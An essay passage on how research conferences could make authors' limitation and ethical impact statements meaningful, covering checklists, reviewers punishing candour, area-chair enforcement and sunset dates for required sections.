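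A shared checklist could also save time. FG 2025's *Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines*, from a conference on face and gesture recognition, give authors and reviewers the same few yes-or-no questions, and reviewers can refer to a problem by its number. But a checklist is easy to complete without thinking. Someone could answer yes to the first question, which asks whether they have read the guidelines, without having read them.

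Theorists can fairly object that they don't know how people will use a proof, but they do know what it assumes. One theorist whom Smith and colleagues interviewed defined a limitation as what happens "when the assumptions are removed", and a paper can state that exactly. Another participant said that speculative warnings can themselves do harm, and gave the example of advice to pregnant women that lasted for decades without evidence. Theorists with no particular use in mind should therefore be free to say so without speculating further. The danger is that applied researchers will use the same excuse.

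The fear that reviewers punish candour is harder to answer. More than half of the participants in Smith and colleagues' study touched on it. One said that authors could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and another left out limitations that mattered to society because other papers didn't discuss them. Some conferences tell reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and harms, and *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) includes this instruction in a prompt for AI reviewers.

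Such an instruction is only a statement of good intentions unless someone enforces it. Area chairs could require any reviewer who cites an admitted limitation against a paper to explain which of its claims the limitation undermines. If it undermines the main claim, the reviewer is right to object, and the authors should have claimed less. If it undermines none of them, the chair can ignore the objection. Authors might still learn to admit only harmless limitations, so reviewers would have to keep looking for serious ones.

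Any required section can become routine, as the positionality statements at FAccT show. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that impact statements could become another "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, and urged researchers to think about consequences before starting a project. Funders can require this, as the Stanford review panel does, but conferences usually see only the finished paper.

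Conferences can still ask for more than new wording. For 2027, FAccT will give some authors time to revise their papers, and reviewers will then read them again. A reviewer of the drone paper could request a test on photographs of children, or at least a narrower claim, instead of another paragraph about responsibility. Chairs could also give each new required section an end date, and renew it only if a random sample of papers showed that it had led authors to add a test, drop a claim or tell readers something they could use. The end date would have no effect if the chairs renewed the section every year without reading the sample.
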